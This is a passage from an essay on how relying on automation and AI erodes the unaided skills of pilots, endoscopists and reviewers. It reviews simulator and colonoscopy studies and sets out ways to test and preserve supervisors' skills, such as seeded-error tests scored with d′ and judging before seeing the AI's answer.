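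Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and follows it, and asked the 16 pilots to navigate by radio beacons and charts, which none of them ever practised. They could still work the equipment. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one reached it. But many failed to keep checking the chart to see where they were and what came next.

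- Four pilots missed a descent to an altitude that they had read from the chart and said aloud.
- Four did not set the final approach course, and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing.
- Another three announced that point at least three nautical miles too early or too late.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

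Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the navigation errors on the researchers' list.

The last part of the experiment tested fault diagnosis. Without telling the pilots, the researchers switched off the system that announces instrument failures, then introduced three faults.

| Pilots who | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed on all displays |
|---|---|---|---|
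| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but far fewer checked the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators, which were working. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. With false airspeed, the fault that began the loss of flight 447, no display was reliable. All but one pilot followed the false reading until they triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. Half triggered it no more than twice, and the others triggered it between 4 and 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power.

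Seven of the pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover a few familiar failures without teaching a general way to handle strange ones. With groups this small, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the result doesn't support the idea that this kind of training is enough.

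The researchers also asked pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% when they flew by raw data. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in these errors between pilots. They also set off the stick shaker more often during the airspeed failure, and this correlation was even stronger (0.76, where 1 would be perfect). Mind-wandering was not significantly linked to errors in controlling the aircraft.

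Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their cognitive skills in use by following what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let their thoughts drift. That may be right, but the pilots reported their thoughts in the same sessions in which they flew, so some may have just been less attentive that day. Separating inattention from lost skill would have required measuring attention in ordinary flights over months and seeing whose skills declined.

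### What fades when pilots stop flying

After their inventory of airline skills, Lubold and colleagues ran a simulator study of 24 pilots in three groups of eight. One group met the US recent-experience requirement for airline pilots. The second had last flown the aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and the third 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the other half flew a Boeing 737 simulator. The simulated flight went from Phoenix to Los Angeles and included seven scenarios. The researchers analysed what the pilots said aloud, video, and records of the flight.

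Pilots' knowledge of the automation seemed to fade most, particularly of how the flight computer, autopilot and autothrottle work together and what their mode displays mean. Their memory of rules of thumb also appeared to fade, and some had trouble remembering company procedures or where to find information on the displays. They still knew the standard profile of a flight, the basic principles of the controls and engines, and local facts such as the terrain around Phoenix.

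Among cognitive skills, collecting information, combining it and estimating looked more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. The pilots who had been away longest used the first three slightly less often. This evidence is fairly weak, because there were only four pilots per group for each aircraft and a pilot who says less aloud is not necessarily thinking less. Still, it suggests checking those three skills first. A supervisor may be able to plan sensibly and explain the plan clearly, but have gathered too little information to base it on.

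Half of the 24 pilots struggled to program and verify a hold, the looping pattern an aircraft flies while it waits. This difficulty was spread across the groups and unrelated to time away. Pilots also differed widely in planning and prediction, regardless of group. Perhaps some had never learned these skills well, or had not needed them for years even while flying every week. A rule based only on the date of someone's last flight would miss such weaknesses.

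Eleven pilots from the two groups that had stopped flying came back five months later to repeat the scenarios. Retesting the same people measures decay better than comparing different groups, which may have differed from the start. But the first session gave the pilots a full practice flight, so their second scores don't measure how far they would have declined with no practice at all. None of the pilots who were still flying took part in the follow-up, so there is no way to separate the effect of time away from flying from the effect of having flown the scenarios before.

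The pilots were sometimes wrong about how they had performed. The groups reported similar workloads, although the researchers saw signs that the pilots who had been away longest were overloaded during take-off, climb, arrival and approach. Lubold and colleagues recommend teaching pilots to assess themselves. An organisation shouldn't use its supervisors' confidence to decide who needs training until it has shown that they can assess themselves accurately.

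### Whether automation is the cause

Neither study of airline pilots can establish that automation destroys cognitive skill but spares manual skill.

Casner and colleagues could not measure a decline, because they tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of similar pilots who had spent their careers without automation. The difference between the manual and cognitive results does not prove that one skill fades faster, since the cognitive tests may have been harder. Automation is a plausible cause of the navigation problems, because every pilot had once learned to use radio beacons, but a computer had taken over the job and none still practised. The case for blaming automation is weaker for diagnosing faulty instruments. Instruments seldom fail in any cockpit, and three of the 16 pilots did not report getting much practice with puzzling readings during their first training.

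Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, attributes to Casner and colleagues a finding that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30% over four months without practice, and uses it in a model that recommends how often pilots should train. The 2014 paper contains no such finding. In that paper, 30% is the variation in navigation errors linked to mind-wandering, and four months is the gap in the Mengelkoch experiment. An exponential curve based on a 30% loss in four months would put a pilot below 80% of their original skill after two and a half months, so an airline could adopt a precise-looking training schedule that isn't based on any measurement of decline.

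Lubold and colleagues compared pilots by how long they had been away from flying altogether. These pilots had stopped using the automation as well as the skills it replaces, and their knowledge of the automation seemed to fade most. A pilot who flies an automated aircraft every week keeps using that knowledge. The study is therefore evidence about skill decay in general and provides little evidence about deskilling. It is most useful to an organisation whose supervisors return from long leave or a posting elsewhere.

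Isolating the effect of automation would require testing the unaided performance of two similar groups before and after they do the same work, one with the machine and one without. Volz tried this in an experiment with students. For working pilots, the nearest substitute is to compare those with different amounts of recent practice.

Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) examined how well airline pilots flew manually in relation to their recent flying. Casner and colleagues describe the weaknesses that study found as a kind of rustiness, with few errors large enough to matter in operation. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand using raw data. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total flying experience.

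This result may not contradict the finding that manual skills survive, because the studies measured performance differently. Casner and colleagues counted a deviation only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or moved the course needle to the edge of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots stayed on the path, which can reveal a loss of precision long before anyone exceeds a limit. Their comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because both groups use it and their schedules and routes differ.

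Both studies concern manual control, but their findings about experience probably apply to interpretive work too. Twenty years of reading scans is poor evidence that someone can read one unaided today if AI has marked every scan for the past three years. A better record would show how many cases each supervisor has recently interpreted without seeing the machine's answer.

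## Testing whether supervisors can still work unaided

A record of unaided cases shows how much practice a supervisor has had, but not how well they now perform. Supervisors' own opinions are a poor substitute for a test, since the pilots in the simulator study sometimes misjudged how well they had flown. The organisation has to measure supervisors' performance with the machine switched off. Researchers in Poland came close to doing this in ordinary hospital work, and the dispute over their results shows what a good test needs.

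### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can watch the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how endoscopists who regularly used such software performed without it.

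Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers used past records to compare examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while people got used to the system. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

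| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. Detection of cancers and advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients, did not fall, but these lesions were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

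### Why the fall is hard to interpret

An adenoma detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas and how many the endoscopist finds, and nobody knows how many patients in either period had them. Patients examined after AI was introduced included more men, which should have raised the rate, but were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but not for unrecorded differences, and the records gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

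Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. The paper also lacks data on how long endoscopists inspected the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

The endoscopists also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggested that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose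 a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

Two of the study's figures support that doubt. First, the endoscopists still did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so their skills had little opportunity to decay through disuse. Second, the 734 examinations that used AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI.

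Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation for the second figure. If exposure to AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, then trials that compare examinations with and without AI in the same period will exaggerate its benefit. In their data, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than unaided detection in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than unaided detection before the exposure to AI.

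They suspect that endoscopists came to rely on the software and became less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when the AI was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation. They suggest that endoscopists may spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall, which becomes unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills needed without AI. Both explanations involve a change in how endoscopists search, and neither requires that they have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. A fixed search routine might correct changed habits, but an endoscopist who can no longer recognise an adenoma needs retraining.

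In a reply published with that letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Gan and Gan describe a suitable design, in which an organisation gives a tool to its teams in random order and compares teams that have it with those still waiting. Randomly assigning some teams to extra training as well could show whether practice prevents the decline.

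### Two later studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

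| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group did better while the AI was on. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group showed a significant change between the two periods without AI.

This result conflicts with the Polish study less than it seems to. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval for the change in odds runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish endoscopists were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once AI is removed. Each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 examinations in the final phase, so anyone whose skills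 had slipped had time to recover them, and the average would hide the early misses, which matter most during an outage.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,712 patients over three years at a Yokohama hospital with AI in half its examination rooms. Endoscopists who had started with detection rates of at least 25% maintained higher rates without AI, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. But endoscopists may improve over three years through ordinary experience, which could conceal a loss caused by AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the result but noted that the study covered a single centre and that some of its authors had developed the AI system. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish decline as concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, when everyone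 in the Polish study was experienced.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Yokohama examinations without AI had found more large adenomas and cancers, and suggested that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. The Yokohama team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small (31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that unmeasured differences between patients were a likelier explanation. But if the patients examined without AI did have more disease, that alone would have made unaided detection look better.

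The colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI erodes skill, but they do not rule out a modest loss. They are most relevant to other work in which software marks where to look, such as reading scans, and less relevant to reviewing code or accounts, where the reviewer can stop and reread.

### Building a test with known answers

A training manager can avoid the main weakness of these studies by using cases whose answers are already known. Gan and Gan set out the main elements of such a test, which an organisation could run as follows:

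1. Name the error that people must catch, how quickly they must catch it, and what information they will have when the machine is off. "Bad code" is too vague to test. "A change that lets one customer read another's records" is specific enough.
2. Collect cases with known answers. For scans, these could be old images where a biopsy or a later scan settled the diagnosis. If real errors are too rare, plant seeded errors in cases that experts have already checked. The sound cases need checking just as carefully, or a reviewer who finds a genuine error that everyone else missed will appear to have raised a false alarm.
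3. Test each person with the machine and without it, using different cases of similar difficulty. Half the group should start with the machine and half without it, so that practice during the test doesn't favour either condition.
4. Count false alarms as well as misses, because someone who rejects every case will catch every error. If decisions have a deadline, record the time taken too.
5. Repeat the test at regular intervals with new cases, and record how much unaided work and training each person did in between.

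Variants of this method already exist. Nuclear reactor operators practise with simulated abnormal events as part of their requalification, and software testers plant faults in programs to see whether their tests find them. An organisation can also plant errors in live work, but someone must keep a list of them and remove each one before it reaches a patient, a customer's accounts or a running system.

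### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer may find fewer errors because they have become worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones, or because they have become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the ability to tell the cases apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who flags sound cases as often as faulty ones has a d′ of 0.

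Suppose a reviewer takes a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, and a similar test a year later.

| | First test | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 100 | 80 | 65 |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged, out of 100 | 10 | 6 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −1.55 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 1.94 |

The reviewer found 65 errors, down from 80, but also raised fewer false alarms. If d′ had stayed at 2.12 while the reviewer became cautious enough to flag only 6 sound cases, they would have found 71 or 72 errors. Greater caution therefore accounts for more than half of the fall, and at most six or seven of the extra misses could be due to lost skill. Caution still lets errors through, but the way to correct it is to agree on when to raise an alarm. A manager who looked only at the errors found might instead send the reviewer for retraining, but extra practice at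 finding errors would not correct the caution.

The formula assumes that faulty and sound cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. Testers can check this by asking for a confidence rating on each case and calculating d′ at several levels of confidence. If d′ rises or falls steadily across those levels, the testers need a different index. The formula also fails when someone flags 0% or 100% of either the faulty or the sound cases, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of cases flagged and 1 to the total, separately for faulty and sound cases.

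The measure d′ applies to yes-or-no judgements, such as screening scans, approving payments and reviewing code for a particular flaw. An operator diagnosing a plant fault has to choose among many possible causes, so a test should also score whether the diagnosis was right, as Casner and colleagues did with faulty instruments.

### How many cases a test needs

The drop in d′ from 2.12 to 1.94 could easily be chance. Gan and Gan use a standard approximation for the sampling error of d′:

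(standard error)² ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ (N₁h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (N₀f²)

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound cases. The letters h and f stand for the heights of the normal curve at z(H) and z(F).

The standard error is about 0.22 for the first test, 0.24 for the second, and 0.33 for the change between them, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.82 to a rise of 0.46. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of the observed size, each test would need about 2,500 faulty and 2,500 sound cases, far more than anyone could ask one reviewer to read. With 100 of each, the test would reliably detect only a very large decline, such as a fall from 80 errors found to about 50 with no change in false alarms.

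A small test can show that someone is far below a fixed standard even when it can't show whether they have declined since last year. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff have a d′ of 1.65 without their checker, but need 2.93 to catch 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases. That gap is about five times the standard error of a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases.

Adding sound cases also reduces uncertainty, and they are usually easier to obtain than faulty ones. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases. In Gan and Gan's example, increasing their number from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error from 0.25 to 0.16.

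An organisation can also pool its reviewers' results. Twenty-five reviewers who each read 100 faulty and 100 sound cases provide 2,500 readings of each kind, enough to detect the small decline in the example if their performance all changes by similar amounts. The pooled result can show that the group needs more practice, but not which members need it.

Repeated tests can also estimate what share of a skill survives from one test to the next, which an organisation needs to calculate how much skill to hold in reserve. Chance distorts this estimate, because people who did well by luck will seem to decline and those who did badly by luck will seem to improve. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to adjust for the error in the other. For the same reason, a refresher course may not account for all the improvement among people chosen for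 their low scores.

### Finding automation bias

van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. Adding the machine's own score on the same cases shows how well the person and the machine work together.

If the person and the machine provide independent evidence, and the person uses both fully, Gan and Gan's model predicts that:

(aided d′)² = (unaided d′)² + (machine's d′)²

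If the reviewer who scored 2.12 unaided works with a machine that scores 2.50, the two together should score about 3.28. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer alone would find 80% of errors, the machine alone 89%, and the two together 98%. A reviewer who scores only 2.50 with the machine's help is adding nothing to its results, and one who scores less is making them worse, perhaps by overruling the machine when it is right.

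A result below 3.28 can have causes other than automation bias. The same errors may be hard for both the person and the machine to detect, in which case their evidence overlaps. A machine that reports only "pass" or "fail" also gives the reviewer less information than one that reports how suspicious a case is.

Errors that the machine misses can help separate these explanations. Suppose a test includes 40 of them. Reviewers who cannot see the machine's output find 24, while similar reviewers who see that the machine passed these cases find 12. People can find most of these errors unaided, so their evidence does not overlap much with the machine's, but seeing the machine's output led reviewers to dismiss half of the errors they would have found. Some deference is sensible, because a pass from a good machine is evidence that a case is sound. Deference is excessive if reviewers reject so many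 of their own correct suspicions that their aided score falls well below the prediction.

In a mammography experiment reported in VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, when AI gave wrong suggestions, the least experienced readers interpreted 20% of the images correctly, moderately experienced readers 25%, and the most experienced 46%. This suggests that experience offers some protection against bad advice. Measuring how much harm the advice did requires a comparison without AI, because some readers might have got the same images wrong anyway.

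### How tests can mislead

People usually try harder when they know they are being tested. An announced test therefore measures their ability, while errors planted without warning in ordinary work measure their usual performance. A reviewer who finds 80% of errors in an announced test but 55% of similar ones in daily work probably has an attention or workload problem. This comparison could have helped in the Polish study, where nobody could tell lost skill from reduced effort. The organisation should tell staff in advance that it plants errors, but not when or where.

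If half the cases in a test contain errors, a reviewer soon learns to expect them, but in real work perhaps one case in a thousand does. Planting a few errors among many ordinary cases is more realistic, although it takes months to collect enough results.

Familiar cases inflate test scores. Reviewers may remember a striking scan from a teaching collection, or hear about a planted error from a colleague who has already taken the test. They may also have practised only on the kinds of cases the machine handles well. If the organisation expects people to take over when cases fall outside the machine's range, the test must include unfamiliar cases of that kind, such as the post-surgery chest scans in the hospital example.

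Planted errors can be too easy to spot, or leave clues that real errors don't. An altered image may have a visible edge, and a fault inserted by hand may not match the style of the surrounding code. Before using planted errors, the organisation can mix them with real ones and ask experts to tell which are planted. If the experts can tell, reviewers may be able to as well.

For people who check AI-produced research, Gan and Gan suggest planting errors such as an inappropriate statistical test, a reversed sign, or test data that has leaked into the training data. Even if the planted errors are realistic, a reviewer could find them all and still miss a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant. Whenever a real error gets past the reviewers, the organisation should add similar ones to the next test.

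## Keeping skills in use through unaided work

Tests show whether supervisors can still do the task alone, but tests are too infrequent to keep the skill in use. Supervisors need regular practice, and their existing work offers the most opportunities for it. An organisation can build practice into that work in four main ways.

| Method | What it exercises | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
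| Automation off for a shift or a day | The whole task, including sorting the queue and working without the machine's measurements or drafts | Slower work, and errors that the machine would have caught | Managers pick quiet days, so people practise only on easy work |
| Alternating aided and unaided cases | The judgement itself, in smaller and more frequent doses | The same for each unaided case, plus switching between two ways of working | The gaps between unaided cases grow too long, or nobody tells people what they got wrong |
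| Recording one's own judgement before seeing the machine's | Searching and interpreting, potentially on every case | Some or all of the time the machine was meant to save | People enter a token answer, or stick to their own answer when the machine is right |
| Active monitoring | Keeping track of the work, estimating and predicting | Attention that other tasks also need | It becomes box-ticking, and the task itself goes unpractised |

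### Periods with the automation off

A day without the machine comes closest of the four to a real outage. In the hospital whose AI reads chest scans, radiologists would have to find the urgent cases in an unsorted queue, search unmarked images and write their own reports. Hiding the AI's marks on single scans lets them practice only the searching. Aviation regulators already encourage something similar by advising airlines to let pilots fly by hand in quiet phases of flight.

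Little evidence shows how much of this practice people need. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a simulation of 100 people who delegate work to AI. When they had to do 10% of their tasks without AI, their modelled ability settled 37% higher than with no such requirement. At 20%, or one day in a five-day week, it settled 92% higher. These figures follow from the model's assumed rates of learning and forgetting. They illustrate why a fixed share of unaided work might help, but they are no basis for choosing one AI-free day a week over two.

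Much shorter periods of unaided work may help with a different problem, inattention. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), people in a flight simulator tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system that checked the engines. They did this for three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over. The engine task stayed automated throughout for everyone else.

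All the groups were poor at noticing failures of the automation during their first 40 minutes with it. The two groups that then had a spell of manual control noticed significantly more failures afterwards. The second group's result suggests that an organisation can reserve these spells for people whose monitoring has slipped.

The ten minutes of manual control probably renewed people's attention or reminded them what normal readings looked like, rather than restoring a faded skill. The experiment followed them for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. The result probably applies to operators who watch a continuous process, such as those in a chemical plant. A radiologist has less to gain because each scan is a new case, with no running process to lose track of. Recent experiments with AI have mostly tested instead how well people work alone after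 the AI is removed.

### Alternating aided and unaided cases

After interviewing pilots about flight planning, Volz tested alternation between manual and automated tools on students. Of the 59 undergraduates who started, none of whom had ever planned a flight, 46 completed all five sessions, held two weeks apart. They calculated headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel. The manual tool was the E6-B, a circular slide rule for pilots, and the automated tool was a tablet version of it.

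Everyone trained on the slide rule until they could pass a practice test without a mistake, then used it in the first and last sessions. In the sessions between, the manual group kept using the slide rule, the automated group used the tablet, and the alternating group switched tools every session. The table shows the average share of correct answers, with tablet sessions in italics.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
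|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Alternating | 0.75 | *0.90* | 0.45 | *0.95* | 0.47 |
| Automated | 0.78 | *0.95* | *0.97* | *0.97* | 0.37 |

(In one place the thesis gives the automated group's first score as 0.95, which is really its score in the second session. The group's reported average fall of 0.40 fits only the lower figure.)

The automated group declined significantly more than the manual group, whose average fall was 0.20. But the final scores did not differ significantly, and part of the difference in decline came from the automated group's slightly higher starting score. The alternating group's decline was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. That group had only 12 people, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference and does not show whether alternation protects a skill.

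The scores on first returning to the slide rule are more suggestive. The manual group scored 0.53 after two weeks away from it, the alternating group 0.45 after four weeks, and the automated group 0.37 after eight. Getting nearly every answer right on the tablet in the meantime did not stop the decline. The decline seems to depend on the time since someone last did the task by hand, so an organisation that alternates should set a maximum gap between unaided cases as well as their overall share. No group took a complete break, so the experiment can't show whether using the tablet was any worse than doing nothing.

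Alternation seemed to keep unaided work from feeling harder. On a workload scale from 0 to 20, the automated group's average rating rose from 4.2 in the first session to 5.7 in the last. The alternating group began and ended at 3.9. This could matter in a takeover, when a supervisor already has too much to do.

Volz deliberately gave participants no feedback on their answers. The manual group's score fell by a fifth of the available marks in the first two weeks and never recovered, despite three more sessions with the slide rule. Some people may have been repeating the same mistake. People doing unaided work therefore need to find out soon whether they were right. A programmer may learn this from a failed test within minutes, but a radiologist may wait months for a biopsy or a later scan. Somebody has to make sure that the result gets back to the radiologist.

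These were beginners with one training session, and experts would probably lose less skill in eight weeks. But experience may not make alternation safe. The endoscopists in the Polish colonoscopy study were in effect alternating, and their unaided detection rate still fell. AI may not have caused that fall, so the result is a reason to keep testing people who alternate rather than to give up alternation.

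### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Every case can become practice if people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus advises, "Do the work first, consult AI second." Experiments support part of this advice.

In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 900 adults to three groups to write a short argumentative essay, and analysed the results of 659. One group could not open the AI until they had submitted their own position and an outline. They then had to compare their points with the AI's, record at least one disagreement and write the final text in their own words. The second group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and the third worked without AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later,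 everyone wrote a second essay without AI, and two raters scored it without knowing which group each writer had been in.

In the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text reasoned worse than people who had never had AI, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect (d = −0.28). People who had started with their own position did not reason worse than the group without AI. But they had spent an average of 14.2 minutes on the first essay, compared with 13.3 minutes for people working alone, so using AI this way saved them no time.

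Liu and colleagues point out that the two groups with AI differed in several ways, including how much they wrote, revised and compared, so the benefit may come from the whole routine and not from the order alone. The drop after 15 minutes came too soon to be deskilling. People who have just copied an essay may simply be less warmed up for the next one.

Other experiments suggest that this kind of design keeps skills from declining but doesn't improve them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted users to think about how they were using an AI assistant. Users who received the feedback let the assistant answer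 less often, but afterwards they performed about as well unaided as people who had never had it. Supervisors will probably also need training if they are to improve their skills rather than just maintain them.

The most informative test for professional work comes from veterinary radiology. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists the same 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own.

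The AI put a red triangle beside any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look about equally suspicious, so a jump in diagnoses there shows the triangle's influence. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged before seeing the answers reported 25% and 40%, so judging first reduced the triangle's influence but didn't eliminate it.

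People who judged first and people who saw the AI's answers first both averaged just over three minutes an image, although individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference. There was no clear difference in overall accuracy, at 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others. On the findings with the most dependable correct answers, people who judged first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%).

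The main weakness was that radiologists who had committed to a judgement rarely changed it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those in which they had disagreed with the AI. Some of this resistance was justified, because only 52% of the findings the AI flagged were really there. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so they must also have rejected a good deal of correct advice. They found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The study did not test whether judging first preserves skill over months.

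If an organisation records the provisional judgements people make before seeing the machine's answer, it can also use them to measure how well each person works unaided. Once the true answers are known, it can calculate d′ from these records without holding a separate test. The records also show who marks every case "normal" and waits for the AI.

The method is harder to apply to software, since writing the code first would defeat the purpose of having an AI write it. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes tools that make learners engage with a problem before they can see or accept the AI's code. Before reading the AI's code, a reviewer could simply write down how they would approach the change and where it is most likely to go wrong. This would exercise the judgement a reviewer needs, though not the ability to write the code.

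### Active monitoring

When the machine has to stay on with its output visible, supervisors can still get some practice by doing part of the thinking themselves. The pilots Volz interviewed did this when they estimated the fuel for a trip before letting software calculate it. A plant operator could predict what a temperature will be in ten minutes and then check. Predicting demands more thought than keeping the written logs that Bainbridge doubted, and it gives less opportunity for the mind-wandering that Casner and colleagues found among airline pilots.

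Evidence is mixed on whether actively controlling a system makes people better at noticing its failures. A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes experiments by Kessel and Wickens in which people were generally slower to notice and recover from a failure when they passively monitored a system than when they controlled it. In earlier studies, including Ephrath and Curry's from 1977, people did better when the system was under automatic control. Controlling a system gives people a feel for how it responds, but it also takes attention they could use to watch for faults.

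The design of the machine limits how much work is left for the supervisor. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids that took over different amounts of a supervisory task. People had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid. A buyer may therefore preserve more skill by choosing a system that points out evidence over one that also makes the decision, although this leaves people with more work every day.

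Active monitoring is best at maintaining supervisors' awareness of the situation and their habit of checking. It does little to maintain the skills needed for tasks the machine still does, such as searching a scan.

### Weighing the harm against the skill

Unaided work can harm the patients or customers whose cases people use for practice. The amount of harm depends on how much the machine improves results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. Counting cancers that came to light only during 39 months of follow-up, the AI found 54.1% and the readers found 43.7%. By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a randomised trial from 2023 in which AI of the kind used in the Polish study brought no improvement in colonoscopy. If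 that holds in a particular clinic, doctors there would miss no more growths when working unaided.

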